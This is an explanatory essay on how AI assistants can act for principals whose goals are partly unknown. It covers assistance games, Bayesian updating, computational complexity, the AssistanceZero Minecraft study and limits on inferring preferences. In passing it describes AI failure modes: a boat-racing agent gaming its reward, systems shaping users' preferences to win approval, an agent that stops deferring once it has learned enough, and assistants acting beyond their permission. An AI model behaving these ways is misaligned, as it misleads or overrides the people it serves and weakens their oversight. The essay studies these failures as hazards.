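# Serving Principals Whose Goals Are Only Partly Known

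## What does it mean to serve someone whose goals are only partly known?

Lawyers, carers, executors, personal assistants and, increasingly, computer programs act on behalf of others. A person or program that does this is an *agent*, and the person or body it serves is its *principal*. Hardly any principal tells an agent everything that matters. Instructions leave things out, a person's behaviour usually fits more than one explanation, and many limits go unstated because the principal never thought to mention them. So the agent has to pursue a goal it knows only in part. Lawyers and doctors have long dealt with this problem, but most of the formal work on it comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with the values of the people they serve.

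The word "agent" means different things in computer science and economics. In computer science, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, and even a thermostat can count as one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this usage doesn't imply acting for someone else. In economics, it does. The principal is typically an employer and the agent an employee with interests of his own, so the employer has to find incentives that will make him do the work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this picture to machines but emphasizes that the machine cannot observe the principal's true goal. Russell remarks that a robot has no interests of its own. That may not be true of every real system, but even without a conflict of interest, a machine can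 fail its principal because it doesn't know what the principal wants.

### An assistant books a hotel

Alice has to speak at a conference in another city, and she tells her assistant: "book me a hotel". She does not mention noise or price. Weeks ago she reserved a room in a guesthouse on the far side of that city, and she does not say whether the assistant may cancel it. (The story grows out of one in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes up: a machine called Rob must decide whether to put Alice in an expensive hotel without knowing whether she would want that.)

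The assistant finds four places with a room available. A motel by the airport is first in the list. The conference hotel, where most of the other speakers are staying, has a bar below the bedrooms that stays open into the small hours. A house by a park, half an hour away, is silent at night. These three charge the full price at booking. A dull chain hotel charges nothing until the guest arrives and lets her cancel up to that day. The assistant can also read Alice's messages, and learns from them that she hopes to talk to two of the speakers about a job and has slept badly for a month.

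Going by the words alone, the assistant books Alice a room at the motel, which counts as a hotel. This is poor service, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that artificial agents should not take instructions so literally. His examples are King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got it, and a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and circled forever without finishing the race. But an agent can also read too much into the words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says requests should be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to pick from, while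 someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten. An agent can thus misread an instruction before any question about deeper purposes comes up. Alice, for example, could have meant a hotel instead of the guesthouse, or a second room for an extra night.

An assistant that considers what Alice is trying to achieve books the conference hotel, because the people she wants to meet will be in its bar. Askell and colleagues call such underlying aims the principal's final goals. A user who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. Aims are harder to infer than the literal meaning of a request. If Alice's past bookings show that she always took the cheapest room, she might like saving money, or her old employer might have refused to pay for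 anything better. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists ways in which preferences can mislead. They may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or "adaptive", which means that people have learned to want little because little was on offer.

If the assistant asks what would be good for Alice, it books the house by the park, because she needs sleep. Gabriel distinguishes what Alice would want if she were informed and reasoned well from what is objectively in her interest. If she knew about the bar, Alice might switch to the park, or she might say that one more bad night is worth it for a job. In the second case, her informed preference differs from her interest, and an assistant that books the park anyway is overruling her. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic", but they leave it to judgment how to do both.

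Alice already has a room booked at the guesthouse. The motel, the conference hotel and the house by the park all take payment immediately, so if the assistant books one of them, she pays for two rooms unless it also cancels the guesthouse. She asked for a booking, but she never said that the assistant could cancel anything or pay twice. An assistant that keeps strictly to what she has permitted books the chain hotel, which it can cancel later, and leaves the guesthouse booking alone. Permission differs from the other unknowns because it determines which ways of booking a hotel are allowed, not which hotel is better. Gabriel makes a related point about morality when he observes that stealing may be in my interest without my being entitled to steal. Similarly, cancelling the guesthouse might be best for Alice, and might be exactly what she would want, without the assistant having the authority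 to do it.

Developers of AI systems now deal daily with limits that nobody stated, because their systems book, buy and delete things. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's rules for its models, says that a model given underspecified instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world, preferring reversible steps and avoiding bad surprises. OpenAI also expects reliability to depend increasingly on "respecting scopes of autonomy". How an agent should infer unstated limits is a separate and hard question.

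An agent may not know what the instruction means, what the principal is after, what would be good for the principal, or what it may do. Writers on alignment often conflate such questions. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), even the difference between values and preferences rarely gets explicit treatment. Separating the questions is useful in practice because the same evidence seldom resolves all four. If Alice writes back "yes, I hate noise", the assistant learns a good deal about which hotel to choose but nothing about the guesthouse. If she writes "cancel whatever you like", it learns a good deal about what it may do with the guesthouse but nothing about which hotel to choose.

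### Probability, updating and expected utility

An agent that does not know the goal can still consider some candidate goals more likely than others. The usual way to make this precise is to give each candidate a probability between 0 and 1, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. The agent's starting probabilities are its *prior*, and its probabilities after seeing some evidence are its *posterior*. Moving from the prior to the posterior is called *updating*.

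Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred users ask an agent for "a word that means happy". Seventy want a list and thirty want a single word, so the prior is 0.7 for the list and 0.3 for the single word. Now one user adds "quick, please", which 14 of the seventy who want a list would add, and 24 of the thirty who want one word. The agent can set aside everyone who would not have added it. That leaves 38 people, of whom 24 want one word, so the probability that this user wants one word rises from 0.3 to about 0.63.

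This step depended entirely on an assumption about how people with each wish tend to talk, which is called a *human model*. If the agent had assumed that people who want a list and people who want a single word are equally prone to hurry, it would have learned nothing from the same message.

To choose a reply, the agent needs to know, besides these probabilities, how good each reply would be under each possible wish. This is measured by a number called a *utility*. Suppose a reply scores 10 if it is exactly what the user wanted. A list sent to someone who wanted one word is a slight nuisance and scores 6, while a single word sent to someone who wanted a choice scores 2. The *expected utility* of a reply is the average of its scores, weighted by the probability of each wish. Before the user's "quick, please", the list has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and the single word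 has 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. Afterwards, the list has about 7.5 and the single word about 7.1.

The list is still the better choice, even though the user is now more likely to want one word. Maximizing expected utility can therefore mean acting against one's best guess about the goal, if getting a less likely goal wrong would be much worse. Similarly, the assistant may think that Alice probably does not mind noise and still have reason to avoid the bar, if a sleepless night before her talk would be bad enough.

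Decision theorists mostly developed these tools for doubt about facts. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain them with the example of an online shop employee who must refund a customer, refuse, or ask to see the product first. The employee does not know whether the product is faulty or whether the customer is honest, but does know what the shop would count as a good result. Alice's assistant may also not know what Alice would count as a good result. The averaging then works the same way, but over possible goals.

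The arithmetic may be wrong to treat the goal as a fact that already exists and that the agent merely cannot see. Alice may have no view about noise until somebody asks her, and the way the assistant asks may help to form it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that interaction partly constructs preferences as well as revealing them, so a system can win approval by shaping what people come to want. Neth also notes that Rob's proposal could change Alice's preferences, and that Rob might then gain by making them easier to satisfy. The agent could instead assign probabilities to what Alice would come to want under each way of asking her. The arithmetic would still work, but the agent would be partly choosing the goal it later serves.

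### Two meanings of "coherent"

Can an agent in this position reason coherently about what its principal wants? The question can be read in two ways, and the answer may differ between them.

In the first sense, an agent is coherent if its way of deciding does not contradict itself. Suppose the assistant ranks the conference hotel above the house by the park, the house by the park above the chain hotel, and the chain hotel above the conference hotel. Whichever it books, it prefers another, so it can keep rebooking until Alice's money runs out. An agent that maximizes expected utility with fixed probabilities and utilities cannot have circular preferences, because it ranks options by assigning each a single number. This is one reason so many theorists take expected utility as the standard of rational choice.

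This standard may be too strict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational agent need not meet it, and that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally consistent but don't form a single utility function. Alice may have no exchange rate between a night's sleep and a chance at a job. An assistant that declines to invent one for her leaves a ranking incomplete but does not contradict itself.

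In the second sense, an agent is coherent if thinking harder does not lead it to drop its doubt. Suppose the assistant starts out unsure whether Alice minds noise. It reasons that Alice reads reviews, that the reviews mention the bar, and that someone who minded would have said so. After a few minutes it is certain that she doesn't mind, though she has told it nothing more. It never contradicted itself, and its probabilities always added up to 1, but if it was wrong about what people say when they mind, it dropped its doubt for a bad reason.

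The opposite failure is also possible. An assistant might remain unsure about Alice's goals but make inconsistent choices, canceling one room and booking another each time its worry shifts.

A person can keep doubting her own judgment even when she feels sure of it. Someone who knows that two glasses of wine make her feel fit to drive does not treat feeling fit as evidence that she is. It is less clear that a machine that trusts its own updating can do the equivalent. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Problem of fully updated deference* raises the worry that an agent unsure of its goal will plan to learn all it can from people and then have no further reason to defer to their decisions. An agent could do this while satisfying every rule of consistent choice.

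### Russell's three principles

Uncertainty about goals became central to alignment largely through Russell. He criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. That works for a puzzle or a game of chess. Outside such settings, he argues, people will hardly ever manage to write down their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine that pursues a wrong objective will also protect it by gathering resources and fending off interference. In the 1980s, AI researchers gave up the idea that a machine could know for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions. Russell finds it odd that they mostly went on treating the objective as known, even for tasks such as recommending a medical treatment, where patients, relatives and insurers may want different things.

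In *Human Compatible* he put three principles in place of the standard model. In slightly shortened form:

1. The machine has one objective, to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

Russell (2017) presented the same three principles on conference slides before the book came out, with "values" where the book has "preferences". They remain a common starting point. Benavoli and colleagues, for example, open with them and with the *assistance game*, which expresses them mathematically. In this model, a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows.

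In the hotel example, the principles cover some of what the assistant doesn't know better than the rest. They easily cover what Alice means and what she is after, which the assistant can learn from her words and conduct. They cover what would be good for her only so far as she prefers it. They don't treat permission separately, so it has to count as one more preference, such as a preference that nobody cancel her reservations without asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the first principle. They want an assistant to be held to the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to agree on, rather than to preferences as such. The second principle covers only the assistant's uncertainty at the start. An assistant that is unsure about Alice on Monday and certain about her by Thursday has fully complied with it, even if it is wrong about her.

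## Can doubt about another's goals be put into a consistent decision model?

An assistant that follows Russell's principles still needs a way to decide what to book when it is unsure of Alice's goals. Averaging over her possible goals is part of this. A full model must also specify what each party doesn't know and how a person's behavior gives evidence about it.

### The hidden goal

The starting point is the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of choice over many steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

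Fern and Tadepalli (2010) adapted this model to helping someone, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues developed it at length in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). In their *hidden-goal* process, a person first picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, from a finite set. The person and the assistant then take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never the goal, and it receives the same reward as the person. A fixed rule gives the probability that the person takes each action, given the state and the goal. This rule is a human model in the sense introduced earlier, and the behaviour it describes need not serve the goal well.

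The assistant's policy has to depend on the whole history, because the current state may not show what the person's earlier actions revealed about their goals. If a user opens the folder "Taxes", looks around and closes it, the state is the same as before, but the assistant now has reason to think she wants something else.

### The assistance game

In the hidden-goal process, the person follows the same rule whatever the assistant infers from her actions, so she never acts in order to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes her a player instead. The paper identifies two flaws in relying on inverse reinforcement learning alone, in which a machine watches someone act, assumes that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and infers the reward function behind it. One is that a robot that learns from a person's mornings that she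 wants coffee could start wanting coffee itself. This is easily fixed by making the robot's objective to maximise her reward. The other is that making coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher slows down, shows where the spare beans are and explains what to do if the pot is left on the heat, and an observer who assumes that every action is an efficient step towards a goal will misread all of this.

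Their model, which most writers now call the *assistance game*, has these parts:

- a set *S* of world states;
- a set of actions for the human, *A*ᴴ, and another for the robot, *A*ᴿ;
- a transition rule *T*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible goals, where the actual goal θ stays fixed throughout the game;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which assigns a number to each state and pair of actions under each goal;
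- a prior *P*₀ over starting states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

A starting state and a goal are first drawn at random from *P*₀. Only the human sees the goal. At each step, the human and the robot both see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot's policy may depend on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, so the robot cannot use them to infer the goal.

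The assumption that both players see the whole state is a simplification. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops it and studies games in which each player may see only part of the state.

Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither activity is rewarded in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a small game about office supplies. The human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The goal θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the worth of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take the two staples as a sign that she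 strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a human who considered only her own turn would do so only at 0.5.

### From two players to one

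To find the robot's best policy, a designer can first specify a rule for the human's behavior, πᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ), which gives the probability that she takes action *a*ᴴ in state *s* if her goal is θ. The human then counts as part of the environment again, as in Fern and colleagues' model, and the robot is the only agent. Its problem is now a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which only θ is hidden.

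Such an agent keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each goal. After each human action, it multiplies the probability of each goal θ by πᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards, taking into account what it may learn later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove a result without fixing the human's behaviour in advance. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each of them a rule to follow. The human's rule specifies what to do under each goal she might have. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP, in which each hidden state combines a world state and a goal. It follows that some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The researchers concede that nobody can program a human and a robot to follow one agreed plan. Somebody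 therefore has to supply a model of the human for a real assistant.

The same construction applies to assistants that work through conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) represents goals as plain-language descriptions of what a user might intend and includes messages among the actions. Assuming a fixed policy for the user again turns the game into a POMDP.

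### The hotel, worked through

In the simplest version of Alice's case, she has one of two goals, "quiet" or "cheap", and the assistant can book a quiet hotel, a cheap one, or a third that is tolerable on both counts.

| Booking | Worth if Alice wants quiet | Worth if Alice wants cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hotel | +10 | −10 |
| Cheap hotel | −10 | +10 |
| Middling hotel | +4 | +4 |

With a prior of one half for each goal, the quiet hotel and the cheap hotel each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. The middling hotel has an expected utility of 4, so the assistant books it, even though it is not the best choice under either goal.

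Now Alice mentions that the last place she stayed was rather lively. According to the human model, people who want quiet are four times as likely to say this as people who want to save money. The odds that she wants quiet therefore rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 0.8. The quiet hotel is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, the cheap one is worth −6, and the middling one is still worth 4, so the assistant books the quiet hotel.

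If *p* is the probability of "quiet", the quiet hotel is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. This exceeds 4 when *p* is above 0.7, and the quiet hotel then becomes the best choice. By symmetry, the cheap hotel is best when *p* is below 0.3. A remark only twice as likely under "quiet" would have raised *p* to two thirds and left the choice unchanged. Two such remarks, in either order, would raise it to 0.8 and change the choice if, given the goal, neither remark makes the other more or less likely.

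An assistant that guessed a goal at random, in proportion to its belief, and then served only that goal would do worse on average in the hotel example. At even odds it would book the quiet hotel half the time and the cheap one half the time, for an average of 0, and would never book the middling one. With a belief of 0.8 in one goal, it would average 3.6 instead of 6. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares guessing with averaging over goals in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. Where the quickest route to the likeliest goal would have cut off another likely one, the assistant that averaged over goals kept both within reach, and the guessing assistant was less safe. But averaging is only better if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. In the one problem of this kind where the system had inferred the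 goal badly, averaging failed and guessing sometimes helped, because it hit on the right goal by chance.

### When doubt makes no difference

At even odds, the doubtful assistant gives the three hotels expected utilities of 0, 0 and 4 and books the middling one. A second assistant that is certain Alice values the hotels at exactly 0, 0 and 4 would book the same hotel, so nobody could tell from the choice which assistant had the doubt. The same is true at a belief of 0.8, where the values are 6, −6 and 4.

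This is an instance of a general result that *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls well known. An agent in a Markov decision process can replace a probability distribution over reward functions with their average and behave exactly as before. An expected sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the agent can average the rewards first and plan afterwards if nothing that happens along the way can change the probabilities of the goals. But if the agent's observations depend on the true goal, its beliefs will vary with the course of events, and no single average will be correct for all of them.

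The office-supplies game illustrates the result, because the robot acts last and learns nothing more. Suppose the robot expects a human to make two staples when θ is below one third. If it starts out thinking all values of θ are equally likely and then sees two staples, it will think all values between 0 and one third are equally likely. It can act as if θ were known to be one sixth, the mean. Ninety staples are then worth 75 and fifty of each item only 50, so it makes staples.

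Suppose Alice will send a message tomorrow that settles whether she wants a quiet room or a cheap one, and all the rooms will still be available. The doubtful assistant expects to get 10 by waiting and 4 by booking now, so it waits. The assistant that is certain that the rooms are worth 0, 0 and 4 expects the message to make no difference, so it has no reason to wait. The two assistants now behave differently, although their averages are the same. They also differ over choices that keep options open, such as booking a room that can be cancelled.

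If designers want a machine's doubt about its goal to affect what it does, they have to let it keep learning about that goal. A machine that is given a wide range of possible goals and then cut off from further evidence acts just like one with a fixed objective. Asking the principal questions is useful because the machine can learn from the answers, and the argument that a doubtful machine will let people switch it off also depends on its being able to learn.

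### The cost of solving these games

A consistent model is of limited use if no computer can solve it. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in a hidden-goal process is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems take exponential time. The result holds even if the world contains no chance, because the person's behaviour is still unpredictable. This is surprising, since general POMDPs without chance belong to an easier class (they are NP-complete).

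The proof translates a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. In the puzzle, an opponent and a solver take turns setting the variables of a formula made of several clauses, and the solver wins if every clause is true. In the assistance problem, each clause is a possible goal. The person secretly picks one clause and sets the opponent's variables by tossing coins, while the assistant sets the rest and gets a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true. The assistant can guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the solver can always win, so a method for finding the best assistance would also solve the puzzle.

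Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. Someone who cooks or looks for a file, by contrast, reveals the goal by working towards it. Fern and colleagues therefore define an easier class of problems in which the person is competent alone, accepts help whenever it is useful and loses nothing when it is not. In that class, a simple assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the prior, which measures how widely the probability is spread across the possible goals. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals.

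Letting the human adapt to the robot makes the problem larger. A general game between two cooperating players who see different things is harder than a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction avoids that extra difficulty because θ is the only thing the players don't both know. But at every step, their coordinator has to pick an action for the human under every possible goal. With 5 human actions and 10 goals, that makes 5¹⁰ rules to compare, nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

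Recent work looks for special cases and approximations. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which a single human action can settle the goal, so a computer can find the exact solution by planning for one uncertain step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a human and an assistant who play the same kind of game many times. It gives efficient algorithms whose performance approaches a fraction 1 − 1/*e*, about 63 percent, of that of the best joint policies in hindsight. It also proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. An agent with consistent aims can therefore lack the time to work out which actions best serve them.

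### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only on small grids with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. A human has the plan of a house, and an assistant helps build the house without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each block can be one of ten types, including air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

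Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model, trained to imitate recordings of real players, and tried without success to train an assistant for it using PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Alone, the simulated human completed 70.8 percent of the house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. The basic PPO assistant contributed nothing. The researchers think the reward was too noisy, because even a sensible guess about an unknown house is often wrong, and what the assistant could learn most clearly early on was that touching blocks lost points. After much tuning, the best version built 7.2 percent of the house. It was rewarded only for its own actions, and the researchers warn that such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

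Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by using a neural network to search possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant is given neither the human's next action nor the reward, so AssistanceZero's network also learns to predict both. The network gives a probability for each type of block at each place instead of listing 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. During the search, the program simulates its own action and a likely human reply, updates its prediction of the house, and averages the reward over that prediction. The averaging is the same as in the hotel table, except that the probabilities change along each simulated future. With the same human model, this assistant built 27 percent of the house, the pair completed 79.8 percent,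 and the human needed 158 actions instead of 200.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models and found that the choice mattered a good deal. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players badly. They had finished about 80 percent of a house after three minutes, when real people had finished 25 percent. Models that only imitated people predicted single actions well but fell behind over time, reaching 71 percent after twenty minutes, compared with 95 percent for people. Models that combined imitation with planning came close to the real pace and produced the best assistants overall, while the assistants trained with the near-optimal models did worst. These results rest on recordings of only 18 sessions with five people.

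They then compared their assistant with two others whose training imitated common ways of training AI assistants, using one of the combined models as the simulated human. The first learned to predict what a builder would do next, as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The second was the same predictor, trained further on recordings of an expert human helper (supervised fine-tuning).

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
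|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who could not see the plan either. After a practice round, each person built the same house in every condition, and the order of the conditions varied. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

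These results answer the old complaint that assistance games are impractical beyond toy problems. They do not show that the method beats the way companies train chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage after fine-tuning. The researchers argue that it suits the task poorly, since raters could hardly judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The task also suited the model's assumptions. Every player had an exact plan that never changed, which Alice does not have, and the assistant had practised on houses from the same collection.

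Ordinary assistants do much worse at working out what people want, even when the problem can be described as a POMDP. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) took clearly specified tasks in shopping, coding and professional work, made the requests vague, and had language models talk to simulated users. On average, the models recovered the intended task only 22 to 32 percent of the time. Further training helped, but people still did better.

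### What the prior and the human model carry

An agent with a prior and a human model can therefore be coherent in the first sense while uncertain about its principal's goal. Actual programs only approximate this ideal. AssistanceZero, for example, approximates it with learned predictions.

The prior determines which goals the agent can ever consider and how probable each one is at the start. Updating multiplies probabilities, so a goal that starts at zero stays there. Suppose Alice really wants to stay near her sister, a goal that appears in neither column of the table. When she asks about trams to her sister's street, the assistant can only compare how often people who want quiet and people who want to save money talk about trams. After enough such remarks, it may become almost certain that she has one of those two goals. The standard model also assumes that the goal in an assistance game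 stays fixed, so it cannot represent Alice changing her mind on Wednesday unless a designer redefines the goal as a plan for what she will want on each day.

The assistant uses the human model to interpret everything the principal says and does. The four-to-one ratio came from this model, not from Alice, and the calculation never tests it. Suppose an assistant had the ratio backwards and thought talk of lively hotels came mostly from people trying to save money. It would assign "quiet" a probability of 0.2, book the cheap hotel and expect to gain 6. If the original ratio was right, the booking's expected value is −6.

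## How much can an agent find out about what its principal wants?

An assistant whose human model is backwards misreads whatever Alice does. More evidence would sometimes expose the mistake. If the model implies that she will book the cheapest room and she keeps booking others, the assistant has reason to look for a better model. But some wrong models predict a person's behaviour perfectly. A goal is *identifiable* from a kind of evidence if unlimited evidence of that kind would single it out, and many known results about identifiability are negative.

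### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose Alice always chooses a quiet hotel over a lively one at the same price. At least three explanations fit her choices.

| How Alice chooses | Worth to her of quiet / lively | What she books | What a helpful assistant would book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 / 0 | Quiet | Quiet |
| Takes the worst option | −1 / 0 | Quiet | Lively |
| Takes quiet hotels whatever she wants | 0 / 0 | Quiet | Either |

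Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule in the first column a *planner*. It turns a person's goal into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. Behaviour is evidence only about the planner and the goal together. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal, because a planner can ignore the goal and simply output the behaviour.

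Watching the person for longer cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her does not solve the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour, and the agent needs an assumption about how they relate to her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

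Caution offers little protection, because for any way of acting there is some goal under which the agent falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The paper takes this theorem from work on corrupted reward signals. If the assistant has to choose between two hotels for Alice, she may have wanted whichever one it doesn't book. Tossing a coin halves the expected loss in the worst case, and no other method does better.

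### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Almost anyone would reject the second and third rows of the table as contrived. In science and machine learning, the usual way to reject contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones (Occam's razor), using a prior that favours short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this works here, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

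Any planner and goal that reproduce Alice's behaviour form a program for that behaviour once a few lines of code are added to apply the planner to the goal. Apart from those lines, they can't be shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But "takes quiet hotels whatever she wants" is just a program for the behaviour with an empty goal attached, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. The opposite of the true explanation is about as simple as the true one, because it differs only by a minus sign on the goal and another on the planner.

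The paper also conjectures that the true explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones, because a planner that describes a real person has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wishes has to separate them from many such quirks. People also disagree about what counts as a quirk. Americans and Indians, for example, gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Anyone who decides which parts of Alice's behaviour are mistakes is adding information that her behaviour does not contain.

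Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument depends on the programming language, because program length does. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation has a one-character name. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code, but nobody has a settled definition of "reasonable". Still, it is hard to think of a sensible language in which adding a minus sign takes a lot of code. Even if the conjecture about length turned out to be false, a preference for simplicity would not distinguish Alice's goal from its opposite, and her assistant must at least be able to tell those two apart.

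### What a perfect chooser leaves open

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner, which means assuming either that people choose the best option or that they choose partly at random and favour better options to a known degree. If Alice always chooses what is best for her and the assistant knows it, the assistant can rule out the opposite goal, but several others remain possible.

Some of the remaining doubt is harmless. If the assistant doubles all of Alice's utilities, or adds 5 to each, her best choice stays the same. Other doubt is harmless only until circumstances change. Suppose a hotel assigns courtyard and street rooms by coin toss, and Alice prefers it to a dull room elsewhere that is worth 4 to her. A courtyard room may be worth 10 to her and a street room nothing, or the reverse. The average is 5 either way, so the assistant cannot tell from her bookings which goal is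 hers. This does not matter while the hotel tosses coins, but once guests can pick their rooms, an assistant with the wrong goal will ask for the room she dislikes.

Alice's choices at another hotel, where nine rooms in ten face the street, would settle the question. So would asking her to compare two definite stays, one with each view. Armstrong and Mindermann note that ambiguities of this kind can disappear if one watches a perfect chooser in enough different environments, but the ambiguity between planner and goal may remain. Different kinds of data leave different ambiguities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked these out formally for several popular kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of events. They also analysed how the remaining ambiguity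 affects the tasks for which people use the learned reward, so that a designer can look for data whose ambiguities do not harm the task at hand.

If Alice always ranks definite stays correctly, the assistant learns the order of her preferences but not their strength. She would give the same ranking whether the quiet, middling and cheap hotels were worth 10, 4 and −10 to her or 10, −9 and −10. The assistant earlier booked the middling hotel when the two possible goals were equally likely because that hotel was worth 4 under either one. At −9 it would have been a terrible choice. Offering Alice gambles would reveal how strong her preferences are, and so would her mistakes, if she makes more of them when two options are nearly equal.

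### When the human model is wrong

To learn from Alice's slips, the assistant needs to know how error-prone she is, though a wrong estimate is one of the milder mistakes it can make. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a standard model of noisy choice, a wrong estimate has the same effect as multiplying the true reward by a constant. If Alice is twice as consistent as the assistant supposes, it will infer that everything matters twice as much to her as it does. It will still rank hotels correctly, but it may interrupt her too often if its designers fixed the penalty for interrupting in advance.

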